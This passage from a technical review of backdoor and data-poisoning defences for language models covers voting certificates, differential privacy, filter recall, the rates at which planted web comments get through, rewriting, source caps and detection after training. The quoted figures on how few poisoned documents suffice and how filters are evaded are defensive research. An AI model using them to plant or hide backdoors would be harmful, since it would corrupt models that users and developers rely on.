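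A certificate that no token will change is also stricter than most users need. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability, meaning that no token changes, from validity, meaning that the attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful output. Validity is easier to certify because the attacker must win enough votes for one chosen token, not just break up the majority.

The difference was large in their tests on preference data. They used three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and 20 parts, so no certificate for a single answer could cover more than nine changed examples. A plain vote kept about the first six tokens of an answer fixed on average with one changed example, and less than one token with nine. For validity, they measured how far into a known unsafe answer the vote would provably refuse to continue, which averaged 20 to 25 tokens with one changed example and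 8 or 9 with nine.

Ghitu and Wicker also tested an existing attack that poisons 10% of the preference data to make the model bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. That is far more poison than their certificates cover, but splitting the data into 20 parts and voting still reduced the attack success rate in every comparison, in one case from 48.9% to 5.7%. Each part had the same contamination fraction as the full dataset but only about a twentieth of the poison count. This result would be expected if the count matters more than the fraction, although the voting probably also helped.

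These certificates cover only the tuning data. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining would be in every copy and could control every vote. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the open challenges, and their test prompts did not contain triggers. The voting theorem does cover a backdoor planted in the tuning data, but the protection depends on the winning answer's lead in votes on the triggered prompt, which may be smaller than on an ordinary prompt.

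### Differential privacy

Differential privacy can guarantee protection against a fixed number of documents without dividing the data. It was designed to stop a published result from revealing whether any one person's data was used. A differentially private training procedure is random, and adding or removing any one example barely changes the probabilities of its results. If each example is a document, a few documents can't change those probabilities much either.

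In the strictest version, for any two datasets that differ by one document and any outcome *B*,

P(*B* with one dataset) ≤ e^ε′ × P(*B* with the other).

The privacy parameter ε′ sets the limit and has nothing to do with the contamination fraction ε. For *k* documents, the developer can apply the inequality once per document, going from the clean dataset to the poisoned one in *k* steps. The factors multiply, which gives

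P(*B* with *k* poisoned documents) ≤ e^(*k*ε′) × P(*B* without them).

This property is called group privacy. With *k* = 250 and ε′ = 0.01, the factor is e^2.5, or about 12. If clean training has a one in a million chance of producing a model with some dangerous behaviour, training with 250 poisoned documents raises that chance to at most about 12 in a million. If the clean probability is 10%, the limit is above 100% and gives no protection. The formula does not include the size of the corpus.

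The guarantee can also protect a single answer. Suppose a developer trains many private models, each with fresh randomness, and uses their most common answer. That answer is safe from 250 poisoned documents if the models would give it at least 96% of the time without the poison. The other answers then start with a combined probability below 1/(2 × 12.2), or about 4%, which the poison can't raise to one half.

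Practical methods usually allow a small extra probability δ on the right-hand side of the first inequality. This term also grows with the number of documents, because each additional document multiplies the accumulated total by e^ε′ and adds another δ. With the same values, the total after 250 documents is about 1,100δ, so δ has to be far smaller than the probability that the developer wants to rule out. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* obtains tighter certificates by using the whole curve of possible ε′ and δ pairs instead of a single pair.

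The usual way to train a neural network privately is DP-SGD, which shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a set length and adds random noise to the total. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes evidence that poisoned examples tend to produce unusually large gradients pointing in unusual directions, which the shortening and the noise counteract. The shortening caps each example's influence on training, just as limiting the permitted heights capped each height's influence on the mean.

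More clean data helps because it reduces the effect of the noise. Suppose a developer wants the private mean of *n* heights between 0 and 2.5 metres. One person can shift the mean by at most 2.5/*n* metres, and a standard method adds noise with a typical size of 2.5/(*n*ε′) metres. At ε′ = 0.01, that is 2.5 centimetres for 10,000 people and a quarter of a millimetre for a million. The guarantee against 250 false records is the same in both cases, but the larger dataset gives a much more accurate mean.

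*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) found that private learners resist an attacker who can poison only a few items but become vulnerable when the attacker can poison enough. The attacks tested were weaker than the theory allowed, so differential privacy may protect better in practice than the theory implies, or stronger attacks may exist.

Language models can be pretrained privately at a modest scale. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion parameters, trained entirely with differential privacy on the same mixture of data as the Gemma 2 models. Its developers call it the largest openly available model trained this way. It is meant to protect individual pieces of training data, which doesn't require ε′ to be nearly as small as 0.01. At ε′ = 1, a single document can raise the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most 2.7, but the limit for 250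 documents is e^250, a number with 109 digits. Keeping the limit for 250 documents at 2 would require an ε′ of about 0.003, and therefore much more noise, or much more clean data to average the noise out.

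## What must filtering and source control achieve when a few hundred documents can suffice?

A provable guarantee against 250 poisoned documents requires an unusual training method. A developer who trains one large model in the ordinary way must keep the poison out of the data or find the backdoor after training.

Some of the documents that an attacker plants never reach the model, because crawlers skip pages and filters delete them. Let *K* be the number of documents that the attacker plants and *k*, as before, the number that end up in the training data. If the developer's defences remove a share *r* of the planted documents, then

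*k* = *K*(1 − *r*).

Researchers call *r* the recall of the defence.

### How much a filter has to catch

In the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents failed to create a backdoor. To leave at most 100 of *K* poisoned documents, a filter needs a recall of at least 1 − 100/*K*. The table also gives the recall needed to leave only 10.

| Planted documents (*K*) | Recall needed to leave 100 | Recall needed to leave 10 |
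|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 99.99% |

These requirements are the same for a corpus of ten million documents as for one of ten billion. If backdoors needed a fixed 0.1% of the documents, filtering would be easier for larger corpora. Against 100,000 planted documents, a developer with a corpus of 12 million would need a recall of 88% to get down to the threshold of 12,000. A developer with 260 million would need no filter, because the threshold would be 260,000.

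A count of 100 poisoned documents is not safe in general. That many failed to implant one simple behaviour, but Tan and colleagues weakened a chatbot's refusals with about 50 fine-tuning examples. Other behaviours take more documents to implant. The agent backdoor of Hu and colleagues had almost no effect with 2,500 documents, but their main runs used about 500,000, so a filter would need 99.5% recall to reduce them to 2,500. They conclude that filters need near-perfect recall.

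The formula gives only an average. A filter with 60% recall that catches each of 250 poisoned documents independently leaves more than 100 of them about half the time. With about 66% recall, it would leave 100 or fewer 98% of the time.

In practice, a filter's catches are not independent, because one attacker's documents tend to resemble each other. The filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. A filter with an average recall of 99% over a hundred attacks could have caught every document in 99 of them and none in the other. Similarly, two filters with 90% recall each reach 99% together only if they miss mostly different documents.

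### What filters catch now

Developers already filter web data for low-quality text, but fluent poison can pass these filters. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected the output of a public service that gives AI crawlers deliberately wrong text and code. Human annotators found errors such as broken logic or misused functions in 66.5% of the code documents they checked. The filters developed for StarCoder2, an open family of code models, removed only 6.4% of the service's code, compared with 5.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, so they did little better than deleting files at random.

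Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also tested a tool that traps crawlers in endless generated pages. A trivial formatting change raised the share of the tool's output that passed the filters from 16.4% to 91.9%. Neither tool plants a backdoor, but both results suggest that these filters respond to a document's form rather than its content.

Purpose-built detectors can do much better. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for image-caption pairs that had an average recall of 98.4% over 19 poisoned datasets and a minimum of 90.0%. At the average recall, 100 of 6,250 poisoned documents would get through, and at the minimum, 100 of 1,000 would. Three rival filters had average recalls of 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4% on the same datasets, and the best of them would miss about 133 of 250.

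Those results may not carry over to plain text. *RAGuard* (2026) tests a text classifier in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model looks up documents while it answers. The classifier caught only 22% to 23% of the poisoned documents on one dataset, where many were subtle rewrites of genuine documents, and 47% to 49% on another.

### False alarms

A filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1% wrongly flags one in every thousand clean documents, or about 260,000 in a corpus of 260 million. Deleting them all would remove 0.1% of the data, but reviewing them at one minute each would take over 4,300 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. If the filter also caught all 250 planted documents, about one in every thousand flagged documents would be poisoned.

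Language models could do the reviewing more cheaply, but Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found them unreliable at spotting this kind of poison. They gave six models the same written criteria as their human annotators and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the humans themselves.

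A developer who deletes everything a filter flags, without review, can accept a fairly high false-positive rate. The filter in *TraceGuard* wrongly flagged 5.4% of clean examples on average, which would be 14 million documents in a corpus of 260 million. Under the Chinchilla formula, losing that much data raises the data-dependent part of the loss by only about 2%. This assumes the deleted documents are typical of the corpus. If the false alarms fall mostly on one dialect or technical subject, the model could learn much less about it.

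Precision, the share of flagged documents that are poisoned, is a poor guide to how a filter will perform on a large corpus. The classifier in *RAGuard* had a precision of about 85% on a test set in which half the documents were poisoned. Its precision, recall and accuracy together imply a false-positive rate of about 4%. On a corpus of 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, the same classifier would flag about 10 million clean documents and 57 poisoned ones, a precision of about one in 180,000.

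### Trimming a fixed fraction

Another approach, from robust statistics, is to delete a fixed fraction of the data, starting with the most unusual items. When the goal is to estimate an average, this trimming doesn't have to catch every bad point, because a bad point that looks ordinary can move the average only slightly. That reasoning fails for backdoors, because a document can look ordinary in every respect the filter measures and still teach the model to respond to a trigger.

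*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of filters under conditions that favoured the defender. The data contained 5,040 clean examples and 100 poisoned ones meant to make the finished model leak private training data. After deduplication, each filter flagged the 2% of examples it scored as most anomalous, which was about the true share of poison. Most filters caught no poison, and the best caught about 40% of it, which would leave about 60 poisoned examples.

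If 40% of the poison ranks among the most unusual 2% of the data, trimming that 2% leaves the other 60% of the poison, however large the corpus is. Because the contamination fraction falls as the corpus grows, a developer might trim a smaller share, but that would leave more poison in. In a corpus of 260 million documents, 250 poisoned ones are about 0.0001%. A developer who trimmed only that share would delete about 250 documents, and would catch the poison only if almost all of those were the poisoned ones.

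### How many planted documents get through?

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated what share of a web dataset an outsider could alter. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two datasets with about 400 million and 750 million images. They found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack on the two image datasets they checked. They also made the 6.5% estimate for English Wikipedia mentioned earlier, and their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They expected bans and limits on editing to keep real attackers far below these Wikipedia figures.

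Carlini and his co-authors compared these shares with the 0.01% that earlier attacks had required. The attacker's advantage is much larger when counted in images, because 0.01% of the smaller dataset is about 40,000 images. In their own test, 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of that dataset, were enough for one attack to succeed 60% of the time and another over 90%.

Control over a page does not guarantee a place in the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, introduced a method called HALFLIFE for estimating how much poison gets through. They applied it to reader comments, simulating the whole process on saved copies of web pages so that they didn't tamper with real sites. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

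1. **The page has comments.** Of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many pretraining datasets, 3.4% did.
2. **The comment survives conversion to plain text.** The researchers replaced existing comments with poisoned ones averaging about 38 words, and 71.9% survived.
3. **The page passes the filters.** Using the filters of the open dataset Dolma 3, 28.8% of the pages passed the general rules, 40.4% of those passed the language checks, and 47.1% of the rest passed the quality check. Together this is 5.5%.

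The product is about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider within reach of automated posting.

Only the second and third steps remove poison that is already on a page. Together they let through about 4% of it, a recall of 96%. But they also let through only 7.2% of the pages with their original comments, so they remove most pages of this kind whether or not the comments are poisoned.

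The estimate depends on one open set of filters, and companies may crawl and filter differently. It also leaves out protections against automated posting that aren't visible in a saved page, so real inclusion rates could be lower.

The target of 250 may also be too low for comments, which are much shorter than the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used. At about 50 tokens each, 250 comments would contain about 3% as many poisoned tokens as 250 of those documents. Graf and colleagues trained models on text of this kind that favoured one brand over another and contained no trigger. The smallest dose they gave their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, was 0.001% of its training tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. This dose raised the share of comparisons in which the model preferred the attacker's brand from 52.5% to 63.7%. After clean fine-tuning, the gap between the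 poisoned and unpoisoned models was only 2.3 percentage points.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl from three web addresses running anti-crawler tools, and one page from such a tool in FineWeb, a released pretraining dataset. The two counts come from different crawls, so they can't be used to calculate what share of these pages survives filtering.

### Measures that limit the count directly

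Some defences limit how many poisoned documents can enter without having to recognise any of them.

Deduplication removes repeated documents, so an attacker who plants 10,000 copies of one page ends up with one. It does little against varied poison. In the HALFLIFE analysis, a deduplication filter did not change how much poison survived. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the poisoning service, and 98% were unique. Deduplication therefore forces an attacker to write varied documents, which is easy with a language model.

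The evidence for **rewriting** is better, at least for artificial-looking poison. Some developers use a language model to rephrase web text into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues rephrased several hundred poisoned pages this way and counted how often the poison survived.

| Poison | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Repetition of the user's prompt after a trigger | 1.0% |
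| Trigger attached to harmful answers | 6.7% |
| Claims that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |

Three of 257 gibberish-backdoor documents survived rewriting, a recall of 98.8%. At that rate, about three of 250 documents would survive, but the sample is small enough that the true survival rate could be as high as about 3%. Claims in ordinary prose mostly survived. Hu and colleagues planted their backdoor most successfully with ordinary prose that stated the rule connecting the trigger to the command, so rewriting would probably protect less well against their attack. Neither group trained a model on rewritten poison.

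Source caps limit how much any one website, account or contractor can contribute. With a cap of 10 documents, an attacker needs 25 sources to supply 250. The cap has to be a fixed number, because a cap of 0.01% in a corpus of 260 million documents would allow 26,000 from one source. The cap should also limit tokens, since an attacker could otherwise write longer documents.

Limiting how much text comes from each website does not stop an attacker who spreads poisoned text over many sites, and an attacker may be able to create new accounts or sites easily. None of the studies discussed here tested whether source caps prevent a backdoor.

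Developers can also sample less from sources they trust less. Keeping a random tenth of the documents from anonymous sources reduces the expected number of poisoned ones among them tenfold, as a filter with 90% recall would, but it also discards 90% of the clean text from those sources. Hu and colleagues recommend giving less weight to anonymous web text but did not test it. Down-weighting lowers the poison count as well as the contamination fraction, whereas dilution lowers only the fraction.

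Provenance records show where each document came from and whether it has changed. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so the content at those addresses may change after the list's makers check it and before a developer downloads it. Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from each file, so that developers can discard any file whose code no longer matches. The makers of six datasets adopted the proposal.

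A hash check catches every file altered after its hash was recorded, but it also rejects files that a website has merely resized or recompressed. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so the check would have discarded 62% of the images still available. It also misses any file that was poisoned before its hash was recorded.

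For web text, Graf and colleagues suggest flagging pages that accept anonymous submissions, treating comments separately from the main text, and comparing copies of a page from successive crawls to find newly added material. They did not test these measures. Provenance records could also help after an attack, because a developer who finds one poisoned document could look up everything else from the same source.

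**Snapshot timing** matters for sites such as Wikipedia, where volunteers reverse most bad edits but dataset builders download a copy made at a particular moment. The copy keeps any bad edit that volunteers had not yet reversed when it was made. Carlini and colleagues calculated that copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of them, given an average of 2.5 hours to reverse vandalism. Holding each copy for a day and applying trusted moderators' corrections before release would raise the share of bad edits reversed from about 50% to 90%.

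Either change would remove about 90% of bad edits, so about 1,000 out of 10,000 would remain. These estimates are calculated from past edits, and they assume that moderators can recognise bad edits and that an attacker doesn't repeat an edit after moderators reverse it.

### Detection after training

Tests on the finished model look for the backdoor itself, so they do not depend on whether poison is measured as a fraction or a count, but ordinary tests are unlikely to find it. The poisoned models of Hu and colleagues scored within one percentage point of unpoisoned ones on general benchmarks after pretraining. After fine-tuning, they never issued the malicious command on a standard set of command-line tasks. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a tester needs about three million prompts to have a 95% chance of including it at least once.

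Researchers try to elicit backdoors by searching for inputs that set off bad behaviour, or scan the model for internal signs of them. Souly and colleagues name detection and elicitation among the defences that need more research. They point out that defenders have an advantage because the attacker must commit to the poison before the defender inspects the data and the model. But searching the training data for suspicious phrases can't rule out a backdoor, because a method they cite can plant one whose trigger never appears in that data.

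For agents, a developer can also monitor what the model does. Whatever the trigger, Hu and colleagues' backdoor does harm only when the agent runs a particular command. They recommend running agents in isolated environments with few permissions, requiring human approval for risky operations, and using classifiers to screen commands before they run. These measures are especially useful when the trigger is an ordinary string that can't be removed from users' requests without making the agent less useful. Monitoring has false alarms too, and it is less suited to backdoors whose only effect is a false or biased answer. Corrective training is another option once a developer knows the unwanted behaviour.

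### What an evaluation should report

An experiment on poisoning should report the poisoned and total numbers of both documents (*k* and *n*) and tokens, so that readers have both the count and the fraction. It should also report the conditions that can change how many examples an attack needs: the order of the data, the number of poisoned examples per batch, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, and how often the trigger appears in clean data. Finally, it should report the number of random seeds and the range of results, because runs that differ only in their seed can have very different success rates.

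An evaluation of a filter should also report recall and false-positive rate at the threshold a developer would use, and the lowest recall on any one attack as well as the average. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 published evaluations of filters against poisoned documents in retrieval systems and found that 12 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold in use. At least eight tested the filter on poisoned documents that repeated the target question word for word, and five others used poisoned documents that could be identified by their length. A filter could score well on these tests by detecting the repeated question or the length, and still miss poison written in another way.

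Kumar and Sahaym warn against relying on AUROC, a common score for how well a filter ranks poisoned documents above clean ones. It summarises performance over all thresholds, so it can be high even when the filter fails at the threshold in use.
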